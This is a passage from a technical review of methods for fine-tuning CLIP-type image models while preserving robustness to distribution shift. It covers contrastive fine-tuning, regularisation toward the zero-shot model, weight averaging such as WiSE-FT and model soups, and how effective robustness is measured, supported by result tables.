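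CLIP learned to match images with captions, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains it to choose among fixed classes. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues proposed keeping the matching task in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2022), which is not the 2026 paper on adversarial attacks with the same title. Their method, FLYP, works as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and write a caption for each from its class name, such as "a photo of a small dog".
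2. Compute image vectors xᵢ and caption vectors yᵢ, all scaled to length 1.
3. Update both the image encoder and the text encoder to lower CLIP's contrastive loss.
4. After training, build the head from class names as for a zero-shot model, but with the updated text encoder.

Apart from a scaling factor, the loss for a batch of B images is

L = −Σᵢ [ log( e^(xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xᵢ·yⱼ) ) + log( e^(xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ·yᵢ) ) ].

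The two terms are CLIP's two matching tasks, image to caption and caption to image.

Accuracy went down when Goyal and colleagues corrected what looks like a slight flaw in using this loss on labelled data. The loss counts the captions of all other images in the batch as wrong answers, even those that describe the same class. In a batch of 512 images from 1,000 equally common classes, an image has about a 40% chance of sharing its class with another image.

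FLYP's contrastive loss itself seems to contribute to its success. FLYP also trains the text encoder and uses a head that reflects similarities between class names, but a version with both properties and an ordinary cross-entropy loss did worse. The researchers could not explain why the contrastive loss helps.

With CLIP ViT-B/16, FLYP beat full fine-tuning from the zero-shot head by 4.2 points on average over seven shifted datasets, and by 1.8 points in-distribution. It beat LP-FT by a little over one point on both measures. LP-FT therefore beat full fine-tuning by about three points under shift, contrary to the results of Nam and colleagues. The choice of datasets may partly explain this, because two of the seven contain satellite images and wildlife photographs, for which CLIP's zero-shot head is poor and a head trained by linear probing should be better.

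FLYP does not preserve all of CLIP's robustness. In *StarFT*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues used FLYP to fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet, then tested the model on Waterbirds, a dataset that places land birds and water birds on land and water backgrounds. Accuracy rose slightly for birds on the expected background but fell by 4.9 points for land birds on water and by 4.4 points for water birds on land, so the model had come to rely more on the background.

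### Preserving part of the zero-shot model

Lipsum-FT, StarFT and SAE-FT each keep a frozen copy of the zero-shot model during training and penalise the fine-tuned model for differing from it, but each method compares a different aspect of the two models.

Lipsum-FT preserves the scores that CLIP gives to arbitrary text. At each step it generates M random strings of tokens (80 in the main experiments, each eight tokens long) and passes them through the frozen text encoder to get vectors t₁, …, t_M. If r and r₀ are the new and old features of an image, the penalty is

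(1/2M) Σₘ (tₘ·r − tₘ·r₀)².

The features can move in any direction that does not change these scores. Nam and colleagues argue that this is better than holding the features still, since the model has to change something to learn. In their runs, Lipsum-FT averaged 62.7% accuracy on four ImageNet shifts, while a plain penalty on feature movement averaged 59.6%.

The random text accounts for only part of the improvement. The team started from the context penalty of Mao and colleagues, which uses fixed captions and compares probabilities, and which gave 43.7% accuracy on ImageNet-A. Replacing the fixed captions with random text raised accuracy to 48.4%. Using squared differences in scores instead of comparing probabilities raised it to 49.2% with fixed captions and 49.9% with random text.

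StarFT tries to preserve CLIP's responses to misleading cues. Kim and colleagues asked a language model what an image classifier might wrongly rely on, and it suggested features such as background, texture and resolution. They turned these into phrases such as "in the mountains" and attached them to the class captions. StarFT trains with FLYP's loss and adds a penalty:

λ · (1/N) Σᵢ KL(q̃ᵢ ‖ qᵢ).

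For image i, qᵢ is the fine-tuned model's probability distribution over the altered captions in a batch of N, excluding those that name the image's own class. The frozen model's distribution is q̃ᵢ, and the KL divergence measures how much the two differ. The aim is for the model to learn "dog" from a photo of a dog on a beach without also learning to treat a beach as evidence of a dog.

On Waterbirds, which the model had not seen in training, its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 40.2%, compared with 25.9% for zero-shot CLIP and 21.5% for FLYP. The improvement over zero-shot CLIP doesn't quite fit the explanation, because a penalty that only stopped the model from learning new spurious correlations would leave it about as dependent on backgrounds as zero-shot CLIP. Replacing the misleading phrases with random ones would help test whether their meaning matters.

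SAE-FT preserves the set of visual concepts that CLIP uses for each image. It uses the sparse autoencoder that Morelli and colleagues trained on zero-shot CLIP, with its decoder W_d. If Δr is the change in an image's features and Δs the change in the strengths of its dictionary entries, the penalty is

λ₁‖Δr − W_dΔs‖² + λ₂ · (1/p) Σₖ (1 − mₖ)|sₖ|,

where p is the number of entries, sₖ is the new strength of entry k, and mₖ is 1 if that entry was active in the zero-shot model and 0 otherwise. The λ₁ term discourages changes that the dictionary cannot express. The λ₂ term discourages new entries, so the model learns mainly by changing the strengths of the old ones. For one picture of a pirate ship, zero-shot CLIP responded most strongly to an entry for schooners and gave the wrong answer. After SAE-FT, both entries were still active, but the one for pirate ships was stronger.

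The dictionary makes the changes easier to interpret but adds little accuracy. On ViT-B/16, SAE-FT scored 82.9% on ImageNet and 64.6% under shift, both 0.1 points above the plain feature penalty. On iWildCam, SAE-FT did better under shift, at 38.1 compared with 34.7, although its three runs had a standard deviation of 1.6. The method is also sensitive to the dictionary's settings. Allowing 32 active entries instead of 16, without retuning the penalties, lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 78.5% to 72.0%.

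### Results from matching runs

The next table gives results from Kim and colleagues, who compared methods on the same two CLIP models. The figures for shifted data are averages over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. CaRot adds a penalty to FLYP's loss when the model's predictions differ from those made with a running average of its weights.

| Method | ViT-B/16, ImageNet (%) | ViT-B/16, shifted (%) | ViT-L/14, ImageNet (%) | ViT-L/14, shifted (%) |
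|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 59.5 | 75.6 | 72.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 84.7 | 65.2 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.6 | 86.2 | 72.8 |
| Context penalty | 81.9 | 62.5 | 86.3 | 71.9 |
| CaRot | 83.1 | 63.7 | 87.0 | 75.6 |
| StarFT | 82.9 | 64.4 | 86.4 | 76.1 |

StarFT completely prevented the loss of accuracy under distribution shift. With ViT-B/16, it matched the zero-shot model's accuracy on ImageNet-R and exceeded it on the other three shifts.

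StarFT has no more effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 than ordinary full fine-tuning. In this table, both are 1.3 points above the accuracy expected from the baseline that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for ImageNet-V2, while the zero-shot model is 6.5 points above it. StarFT's higher accuracy on ImageNet-V2 than full fine-tuning is therefore no more than we would expect from its higher accuracy on ImageNet. Its real benefit is on renditions, sketches and the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A.

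Nam and colleagues compared a different selection of methods on ViT-B/16, with the same four shifts.

| Method | ImageNet (%) | Shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 82.8 | 57.1 |
| Weight penalty (L2-SP) | 82.9 | 57.3 |
| Context penalty | 83.2 | 59.4 |
| Feature penalty | 83.1 | 59.6 |
| TPGM, applied after training | 83.0 | 61.8 |
| Lipsum-FT | 83.3 | 62.7 |

The two tables can't be reliably combined into one ranking, because results for the same method differ between papers. The context penalty's shifted accuracy is 62.5% in one table and 59.4% in the other, and Mao and colleagues' own run averaged 63.0% on the same shifts. The plain feature penalty varies even more, from 59.6% here to 64.5% in the runs of Morelli and colleagues, possibly because they used a stronger penalty. These differences are as large as most of the gaps between competing methods, so we can't tell from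 separate papers whether Lipsum-FT, StarFT or SAE-FT is best. The plain feature penalty is a sensible first thing to try, given how well it did when Morelli and colleagues tuned it.

### Gains that remain after weight interpolation

Weight interpolation requires no extra training, so a new training method should still help when all the models being compared are interpolated. Nam and colleagues tested this for Lipsum-FT. In the table, α is the fine-tuned model's share of the weights, and rows are paired by similar ImageNet accuracy.

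| Training method | α | ImageNet (%) | Shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1.0 | 82.8 | 57.1 |
| Lipsum-FT | 1.0 | 83.3 | 62.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.7 | 82.8 | 62.2 |
| Lipsum-FT | 0.9 | 83.0 | 63.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.5 | 80.9 | 63.5 |
| Lipsum-FT | 0.6 | 80.9 | 63.9 |

Without interpolation, Lipsum-FT leads full fine-tuning by 5.6 points under shift. With interpolation, the lead shrinks to about one point at an ImageNet accuracy close to 83%, and to 0.4 points at 80.9%. On DomainNet, Lipsum-FT has no advantage after interpolation. When both methods score about 87.8% on photographs, full fine-tuning averages 60.5% on the other styles and Lipsum-FT averages 60.3%.

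FLYP keeps more of its lead than Lipsum-FT does when interpolation is added. Goyal and colleagues applied interpolation to every method and picked the mixing coefficient with the best in-distribution validation accuracy. FLYP then led full fine-tuning by 2 points under shift, down from 4.2, and by 1.6 points in-distribution. Its lead over LP-FT remained slightly above one point on both measures. FLYP and interpolation seem to provide partly different benefits, whereas interpolation also provides most of what Lipsum-FT adds.

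### Tuning without shifted images

A method is less useful if it needs shifted images to choose its settings, because the shift may not be known in advance. The main results for LP-FT and FLYP avoid this problem, because Kumar and colleagues tuned LP-FT, and Goyal and colleagues tuned FLYP, by in-distribution validation accuracy. TPGM also learns its radii from target data. When Nam and colleagues ran TPGM, however, they fitted the radii to the same ImageNet images they used for testing. This slightly inflates its 83.0% on ImageNet but does not affect its scores on shifted images.

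Morelli and colleagues chose the strength of SAE-FT's penalty by a search but do not specify which data they used. The choice matters little within the range they report. Raising the overall strength from 50 to 90 lowered ImageNet accuracy from 83.2% to 82.5% and raised accuracy under distribution shift from 64.3% to 64.7%. They settled on 70. Tuning only for ImageNet accuracy would have selected the weakest penalty, which was 0.3 points less accurate under shift than their choice.

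Kim and colleagues describe AutoFT as a method that searches for a training loss using a small validation set of shifted data. Its results are therefore not directly comparable with those of methods that use only the target data.

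## Why does averaging the old and new weights restore robustness?

Averaging the weights of a fine-tuned CLIP model with those of the zero-shot model gives a network that is more accurate under distribution shift than either model, usually with little or no loss of accuracy on ImageNet. Most of the benefit seems to come from combining the predictions of two models that make different errors. It is less clear why one network with averaged weights can do this as well as two separate networks.

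### The method

Wortsman and colleagues named the method WiSE-FT, for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning:

1. Fine-tune the zero-shot model, with weights θ₀, in the usual way to get weights θ₁.
2. Choose a mixing coefficient α between 0 and 1.
3. Replace every weight in the network with the average θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.40 to 0.50, averaging with α = 0.3 gives 0.43. The averaged network runs as fast as any single model.

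When fine-tuning has changed only the head, we can see exactly what the average does. The features g(x) are the same in both models, so the class scores are

g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α) · g(x)ᵀW₀ + α · g(x)ᵀW₁.

The right-hand side is the weighted average of the two models' class scores. Averaging models' outputs is an old technique called an output ensemble. After full fine-tuning, the two sides are no longer equal because the weights of different layers multiply one another.

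### Results on ImageNet

The table shows the large CLIP model, ViT-L/14@336px, after full fine-tuning and averaging.

| α | ImageNet (%) | Average of the five shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| 0.2 | 83.2 | 76.7 |
| 0.35 | 85.7 | 77.4 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| 0.65 | 87.1 | 75.5 |
| 0.8 | 86.9 | 73.3 |
| 1 (fully fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 68.6 |

With α = 0.5, the averaged model beats the fully fine-tuned one by 0.6 points on ImageNet and 8.3 points under shift. It also beats both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model on each of the five shifts. A simple compromise, such as choosing one of those two models at random for each image, would be much less accurate, with 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% under shift.

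Averaging restores only part of the effective robustness lost in fine-tuning. On ImageNet-V2, the averaged model is 1.8 points above the baseline line used earlier, about a third of the zero-shot model's margin. On the average of the five shifts, it is about 28 points above the corresponding baseline, so it regains a little over two fifths of what fine-tuning lost.

Averaging also removes linear probing's advantage under shift. With α = 0.5, the linearly probed model scores 83.7% on ImageNet and 75.9% under shift, and the fully fine-tuned model scores higher on both.

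Wortsman and colleagues looked for a training setting that would do as well. Lower learning rates, fewer epochs, early stopping and a penalty on distance from θ₀ all fell short of what averaging achieved. The one alternative that kept up was itself a form of averaging. It starts a running average μ at θ₀ and updates it after every training step t:

μ ← βμ + (1 − β)θₜ.

After T steps, θ₀ still has a share of βᵀ (β to the power T) in the average. The method is therefore exactly WiSE-FT with α = 1 − βᵀ, applied to a running average of the fine-tuned weights. With β = 0.9999 and 10,000 steps, α is 0.63.

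### Other models and tasks

The gains under shift extend to the other models that the team fine-tuned. The averages below use α = 0.5.

| Model | ImageNet, fine-tuned → averaged (%) | Shifts, zero-shot (%) | Shifts, fine-tuned → averaged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 81.3 → 81.7 | 58.1 | 53.8 → 63.0 |
| ALIGN | 88.2 → 86.3 | 74.6 | 75.0 → 78.4 |
| JFT ViT-H | 85.4 → 82.9 | 65.3 | 69.8 → 72.1 |
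| BASIC-M | 86.2 → 85.6 | 74.5 | 73.2 → 77.3 |
| BASIC-L | 87.5 → 87.9 | 84.1 | 76.3 → 83.4 |

The best α varies by model. Averaging the old and new weights equally (α = 0.5) lowers the ImageNet accuracy of ALIGN and the JFT model by about two points. Both do better with α = 0.8, at which ALIGN scores 88.0% on ImageNet and 77.1% under shift. BASIC-L does better with a smaller α: at 0.5 it is still slightly less accurate under shift than its zero-shot version, but at 0.2 it scores 85.0% under shift and matches its fully fine-tuned accuracy on ImageNet.

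Averaging helped even on satellite and wildlife images, which zero-shot CLIP classifies badly. On FMoW, the satellite dataset, accuracy in the worst shifted region rose from 46.0% to 49.5%, while in-distribution accuracy fell from 73.3% to 73.0%. On iWildCam, the wildlife dataset, the score rose from 39.9 to 46.1 on photos from new places and from 52.1 to 55.8 on photos from familiar ones.

On iWildCam, the zero-shot model's answers are too poor to have contributed much. Perhaps averaging also removes some of the noise that training leaves in the weights. In-distribution results are consistent with this, since accuracy rose on all seven target datasets tested, with gains ranging from 0.6 points on ImageNet to 2.8 points on a dataset of textures.

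### Why averaging networks usually fails

Averaging the weights of two trained networks normally produces a useless one, even if both compute the same function. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by b and then by v. Its output equals its input when v = b = 1 and also when v = b = −1. Averaging these two sets of weights gives v = b = 0, and that network outputs zero for every input. Large networks have far more ways to compute the same function with different weights, such as reordering their hidden units. When two networks start from different random weights, their average does no better than an untrained network.

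For the tiny network, we can calculate the damage. With equal shares, the averaged network's output differs from the average of the two outputs by

−¼ · (v₁ − v₀)(b₁ − b₀) · x.

If fine-tuning raises both v and b from 1 to 1.2, the pretrained network multiplies its input by 1 and the fine-tuned network multiplies it by 1.44. Averaging their outputs gives 1.22 times the input, and averaging their weights gives 1.21 times the input. The difference is proportional to the product of the changes in v and b, so it is very small when both changes are small. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and often stays close to them, which is probably why averaging the weights works.

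Wortsman and colleagues give a more general version. If the outputs of a network change linearly with its weights between θ₀ and θ₁, then

f(θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)) = f(θ₀) + α∇f(θ₀)ᵀ(θ₁ − θ₀) = (1 − α)f(θ₀) + αf(θ₁),

and WiSE-FT is exactly an output ensemble. Real fine-tuned networks come close to this without satisfying it, and the two kinds of averaging do give somewhat different results.

Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the error stays low along the straight line between their weights. Researchers had already found this property between networks that share early training, and between models fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained weights. WiSE-FT extends the idea by using the pretrained model as one end of the line. On ImageNet and each of the five shifts, the accuracy at every mixing coefficient α was at least the average of the accuracies at the two ends, weighted by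 α.

Linear mode connectivity explains why the averaged network still works, but not why it is better than both the old and new networks. One conjecture is that fine-tuning stops near the edge of a low-error region and that averaging moves the weights towards its centre.

### Different errors and different confidence

Combining two models can raise accuracy under distribution shift even if they don't share a starting point. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the outputs of zero-shot CLIP with those of an EfficientNet-B6, a convolutional network that other researchers had trained separately. The EfficientNet alone scored 86.5% on ImageNet and 62.3% under shift. An equal average of the two models' outputs scored 86.2% on ImageNet and 75.9% under shift, where it also beat CLIP alone. The weights of two such different networks can't be averaged, so the improvement must come from combining their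 predictions.

Averaging the weights of a fine-tuned model and its zero-shot version gives similar accuracy to averaging their outputs. Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, compared the two methods on CLIP ViT-B/16. Averaging the weights gave 82.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 60.6% under distribution shift, while averaging the outputs gave 82.2% and 60.2% and required twice as much computation per image.

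Combining models' predictions helps only if the models make different mistakes. Wortsman and colleagues measured how often exactly one of two models was right. Both on ImageNet and under distribution shift, this happened more often with a zero-shot head and a probed head on the same features than with two heads trained on different halves of ImageNet.

Averaging also works better when the model that is right is the more confident one. A model's confidence can be measured by its margin, the gap between its highest and second-highest class scores. The probed model had larger margins than the zero-shot model on ImageNet but smaller ones under shift. When the two disagreed on shifted images, the average's prediction matched the zero-shot model's more often, except on ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet.

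Suppose the models must choose between "dog" and "wolf" for two pictures of a dog:

| Picture | Zero-shot scores (dog, wolf) | Fine-tuned scores (dog, wolf) | Average (dog, wolf) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 5.0, 5.5 | 9.0, 6.0 | 7.0, 5.75 |
| Sketch | 8.0, 5.0 | 5.0, 6.5 | 6.5, 5.75 |

On the photograph, the zero-shot model is wrong by half a point and the fine-tuned model is right by three points. On the sketch, the zero-shot model is right by three points and the fine-tuned model is wrong by 1.5. The average is right on both pictures, even though the method doesn't detect which one is a sketch.

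### Spurious features that cancel out

The averaged model is sometimes right when both original models are wrong. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) found many such images in each of the five shifted datasets. Its example is a brown dog on grass, which the models must classify as a dog, a cow or a camel. One model relies partly on the background and gives the scores (0.4, 0.6, 0), so it answers "cow". The other relies partly on the fur and gives (0.4, 0, 0.6), so it answers "camel". The average of these scores is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which makes "dog" the highest.

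The background and the fur are spurious features, meaning that they occur with the right class in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Much research on robustness tries to stop models from using such features. Lin and colleagues argue that using many different ones also helps, because each then has less effect on the prediction and they rarely all favor the same wrong class.

The proof uses a simplified model with three classes. Each network has learned two reliable features and three spurious ones, and the two networks share no features. Under shift, each spurious feature has a probability p of taking a value drawn at random from the three classes. For one network to favour a particular wrong class outright, all three of its spurious features must point to that class. With p = 0.9, the probability of this is 0.3³, or 2.7%. The combined model has four reliable features and six spurious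 ones, so at least five of the six would have to point to the same wrong class, which has a probability of about 1.1%.

The theory also predicts that averaging can do worse than the better network alone if one network has learned far fewer reliable features than the other.

A simplified model suggests why averaging weights can beat averaging outputs. In this model, a network first selects features and then weights them for each class. A feature that both networks use counts double in the averaged selection and double again in the averaged class weights, so it has four times the influence of a feature that only one network uses. Averaging outputs gives it only twice the influence. The extra emphasis helps if the shared features are mostly reliable and hurts if they are mostly spurious.

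In an experiment with handwritten digits, each image had 32 coloured patches added as spurious features. Two networks with different starting weights scored 71.1% and 71.8% when the colours became unreliable, and averaging their outputs gave 78.6%. When there was only one colour cue, both networks learned it and averaging helped little. The evidence for CLIP is weaker. Heat maps of the image regions that the models relied on suggested that the zero-shot and fine-tuned models used different features, but the maps don't show which features were spurious.

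Lin and colleagues also found a problem with the idea that each model is more confident where it is more accurate. After full fine-tuning, CLIP ViT-B/16 classified only 37% of ImageNet-A images correctly, yet it gave its chosen class an average probability of more than 70%. The result about margins that supported this idea came from models with only a new head. A fully fine-tuned model can be confidently wrong on shifted images, and its mistakes then have too much influence on the average.

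Their remedy, called BANG, fine-tunes the model with two standard methods that discourage overconfidence, then averages the weights as usual. Label smoothing trains the model to give the right class a probability below 1, and Mixup trains it on blends of two images and their labels. When the old and new weights counted equally in the average, BANG raised average accuracy on the five shifts from 63.0% to 64.9% and left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged (81.7% and 81.6%). To check that confidence was the reason, the team divided the weights of an ordinary fine-tuned model by a constant before averaging. With a suitable constant, this did nearly as well as BANG.

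### Averaging several fine-tuned models

Averaging fine-tuned models with each other, without the zero-shot model, can also help. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 72 times with different settings and averaged the resulting weights. A uniform soup averages all of the models. A greedy soup adds models one at a time, from highest to lowest validation accuracy, and keeps each one only if it doesn't lower the validation accuracy of the averaged model.

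| CLIP ViT-B/32 | ImageNet (%) | Average of the five shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.4 | 47.8 |
| Uniform soup | 80.0 | 51.5 |
| Greedy soup | 81.0 | 50.8 |
| Output ensemble of all the models | 81.2 | 50.8 |

The greedy soup improved on the best single model by 0.7 points on ImageNet and 2.9 points under distribution shift. It uses no shifted images, because its validation set is a held-out 2% of the ImageNet training data. It also works for models without a zero-shot head, but it requires many training runs.

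Averaging weights can fail if the models' weights are too far apart. High learning rates can move the weights into separate low-error regions, and averaging the models' outputs then works better than averaging their weights.

Studies disagree on how different the averaged models should be. In *Model soups*, averaging two models helped more when their updates (the changes from the pretrained weights) differed more in direction. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from about 2,400 pairs of the same fine-tuned models. Many of the combined models were worse than the better model in the pair, both on ImageNet and under shift, and the successful pairs tended to have similar updates.

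The first paper compared the combined model's accuracy with the average accuracy of the two models, while the second compared it with the accuracy of the better one. Combining a good model with a bad one can easily produce a model that beats their average but not the better of the two. The second paper also used a different averaging rule, which moves the result back towards the pretrained weights when the updates conflict.

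Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues then tried to get the benefits of a soup from one fine-tuned model. Their method, MonoSoup, splits each layer's update into a few strong directions and many weak ones and scales the two parts separately. It calculates both scaling factors from the weights, so it needs no data. Accuracy under shift rose for all 70 models they tested. The least robust model improved from 36.7% to 42.8%, but the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy improved by only a point. Both factors are between 0 and 1, so MonoSoup, like WiSE-FT, pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values, but it pulls some directions back further than others.

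### Mixing image by image

No single α is best for both test sets. For the large CLIP model, accuracy peaks at about α = 0.35 under shift and between 0.6 and 0.7 on ImageNet. Zhu and colleagues found the same conflict in CLIP ViT-B/16, with peaks at 0.3 and 0.5, and proposed choosing a different mix for each image:

1. Collect the training images that the fine-tuned model gets right and the zero-shot model gets wrong, and store their fine-tuned features.
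2. For each new image, measure the distance d from its features to the k-th nearest stored ones.
3. Average the two models' predicted probabilities, giving the fine-tuned model the share ω = 1 / (1 + e^((d − a)/b)).

The fine-tuned model gets a larger share near the stored images because the zero-shot model is likely to be wrong there. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.6, the fine-tuned model's share is 82% at a distance of 0.6 and 38% at a distance of 1.8. The team chose a and b using in-distribution validation accuracy.

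The method is called variance reduction fine-tuning (VRF). If the zero-shot and fine-tuned models make independent errors with variances V₀ and V₁, the combined error has the lowest variance when the fine-tuned model's share is V₀ / (V₀ + V₁). For example, if the zero-shot variance is 3 and the fine-tuned variance is 1, the best share is 75%. The combined variance is then 0.75, compared with 1 for equal shares. The independence assumption is doubtful, because the fine-tuned model began as a copy of the zero-shot model.

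### Searching for a third model

*MERGETUNE* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) suggests that averaging can fall short because the zero-shot weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁ are too far apart for a low-error line to connect them. The method trains a third model, with weights w, and aims for such a line from w to each of the other two. Ideally, the pretraining loss would stay low between w and θ₀, and the target loss would stay low between w and θ₁.

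CLIP's pretraining data is not public, so they can't compute the pretraining loss. They approximate it with a quadratic formula, assuming that θ₀ is at a minimum and that the loss rises equally fast in every direction. The training loss becomes

L(w) + λ‖w − θ₀‖² + β · (average of L along the line from θ₁ to w),

where L is the loss on the target dataset. The middle term is the L2-SP penalty, which on its own had helped CLIP only a little. It keeps w near θ₀ but never checks that the line between them has a low pretraining loss.

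VRF and MERGETUNE both did better under shift than the weight averages in their papers, but those averages used an α that favoured ImageNet. The next table compares both methods with Wortsman and colleagues' weight averages at several values of α. The results come from different teams, but the teams' fully fine-tuned models were almost equally accurate, at 81.3% on ImageNet and 53.7% or 53.8% under shift.

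| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet (%) | Average of the five shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.4 | 80.5 | 63.5 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.55 | 82.1 | 62.6 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.6 | 82.4 | 61.9 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.7 | 82.6 | 60.6 |
| VRF | 82.3 | 61.8 |
| MERGETUNE | 82.3 | 62.3 |
| MERGETUNE, then averaged with zero-shot | 82.2 | 62.9 |
| BANG, α = 0.5 | 81.6 | 64.9 |

Plain averaging with α = 0.6 matches VRF on both measures and doesn't need a second network or a store of features. MERGETUNE also performs about as well as plain averaging, and gains perhaps 0.3 points when its result is averaged with the zero-shot model. Only BANG is clearly better under shift than every plain average in the table.

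### When averaging does not work

WiSE-FT needs a starting model that can already make predictions for the target task. A network pretrained without labels or text has no head for the target classes, so it needs a trained head before averaging its weights with the fine-tuned weights can help.

Averaging can also fail badly in larger systems. *CARPE* (2026) applied WiSE-FT to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model that takes images as input, after fine-tuning it on ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.0% to 48.1%, and average accuracy on four classification datasets fell from 40.5% to 34.4%. Averaging also cannot fully repair a model that fine-tuning has severely damaged. In ImageNet-RIB, large losses remained after averaging.

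Users of WiSE-FT must also choose α, usually without labelled images from the relevant shift. Choosing it by ImageNet accuracy gives the fine-tuned model too much weight. For the large CLIP model, this would mean an α of 0.6 to 0.7 and a shifted accuracy 1.4 to 2.5 points below the peak, though still well above that of the fully fine-tuned model. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. This value is within about half a point of the best shifted accuracy for both CLIP models, but ALIGN and the JFT model lost more ImageNet accuracy with it. The best α also depends on the amount of training data. When the team trained heads on one image per class, small values worked best, and larger values worked better with more data.

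Some developers avoid the problem by choosing α on the test data. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), which describes a clothing search model, does this and calls it standard practice, with little risk of overfitting because α is a single number. The risk may be low for those benchmarks, but their results don't show which α would suit an untested shift. Developers can also preserve the old abilities during training. In *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026), training a video search model once with a loss that penalised forgetting gave the same result as averaging the weights after training. This removed the need to choose α, but developers still have to choose the strength of the penalty.

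Onda and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP-type model on one set of birds, then averaged the old and new weights in equal shares. Averaging raised accuracy on a different set of birds from 71.6% to 82.3%, while accuracy on the training species stayed at about 91%. They conclude that specialisation need not be irreversible. But this doesn't prove that fine-tuning only hides the old abilities, because the recovered ability may come from the original weights in the average rather than from anything the fine-tuned model had kept.

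No theory yet covers real networks after full fine-tuning. The linear approximation explains why averaging weights should resemble averaging outputs, but not why their results differ. The theory of spurious features addresses those differences, but it assumes that features are perpendicular and that training data is unlimited. Neither can predict the best α for a given model and shift, or how much accuracy averaging will recover.

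## Can the loss be measured fairly, and detected without shifted data?

Effective robustness compares a model's accuracy on shifted data with what we would expect from its accuracy on the target dataset. This comparison overstates the robustness of models trained on other data. Under a fairer comparison, much of CLIP's advantage disappears, along with most of the loss from fine-tuning. The drops in accuracy on individual test sets don't depend on any baseline. Unlabelled target images can give some warning that a model is forgetting other tasks, but the best predictor of accuracy on shifted data needs images from the shifted distribution.

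### The choice of in-distribution test set

Suppose two models both score 60% on a shifted test set. One was trained on ImageNet and scores 75% on ImageNet and 65% on photographs from Flickr. The other was trained on Flickr photographs and scores 65% on ImageNet and 75% on Flickr photographs. The Flickr model looks more robust if we measure the drop from ImageNet, because it loses 5 points and the ImageNet model loses 15, but the ImageNet model looks more robust if we measure the drop from Flickr.

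Shi, Carlini and colleagues found this reversal in real models in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023). They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, the Flickr collection. The CLIP models were mostly above the ImageNet models when they plotted accuracy on ImageNet-V2, the shifted test set, against accuracy on ImageNet, but mostly below them when they plotted it against accuracy on a test set made from YFCC.

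Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both test sets at once. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y is its accuracy on the second test set, the expected shifted accuracy β satisfies

logit(β) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b.

This is a plane instead of a line. Finding w₁, w₂ and b takes many models with different combinations of the two accuracies, so the team also trained models on mixtures of the two datasets. They made the second test set by matching tags or captions to ImageNet's class names.

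The plane fits much better than the line when the comparison includes models trained on LAION. On ImageNet-R, R² rose from 0.22 with ImageNet accuracy alone to 0.98 with both accuracies. The next table gives average effective robustness over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, in percentage points. The team fitted both baselines to models trained on ImageNet, on up to 15 million LAION pairs, or on mixtures of the two. Including the CLIP models raised the first baseline, so the ImageNet models fall below zero in the first column. The team did not use the models in the last three rows for fitting.

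| Models | ImageNet test set only | ImageNet and LAION test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | −5.1 | 0.0 |
| Zero-shot CLIP, up to 15 million LAION pairs | +6.0 | 0.0 |
| CLIP after full fine-tuning on ImageNet | −1.3 | +2.0 |
| CLIP after weight interpolation, α = 0.5 | +8.3 | +4.7 |
| Zero-shot CLIP, 400 million LAION pairs | +22.6 | +1.3 |

Fine-tuning lowered the effective robustness of the smaller CLIP models by about seven points on the usual measure, but not at all on the new one. For CLIP models pretrained on YFCC, the loss shrank from 3.6 points to about one. These figures compare averages over groups of models rather than each model with its own fine-tuned version, so they are only a rough guide. The +2.0 figure also combines very different results across shifts, from +7.5 on ImageNet-Sketch to −2.3 on ObjectNet.

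Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP has no more effective robustness than standard classifiers. This is a fair conclusion about whether CLIP generalises better than its training data would suggest. But for someone choosing between two models with the same ImageNet accuracy, CLIP's advantage on sketches is real whatever its source. The new measure also requires knowing what each model was trained on, so it cannot be applied to OpenAI's CLIP models, which most of the fine-tuning experiments use.

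No choice of baseline changes the raw accuracies. The large CLIP model still misclassifies more of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A after full fine-tuning than before.

### Similar images in the training data

The images in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were chosen to look different from ImageNet's, but they may not look so different from 400 million images collected from the web.

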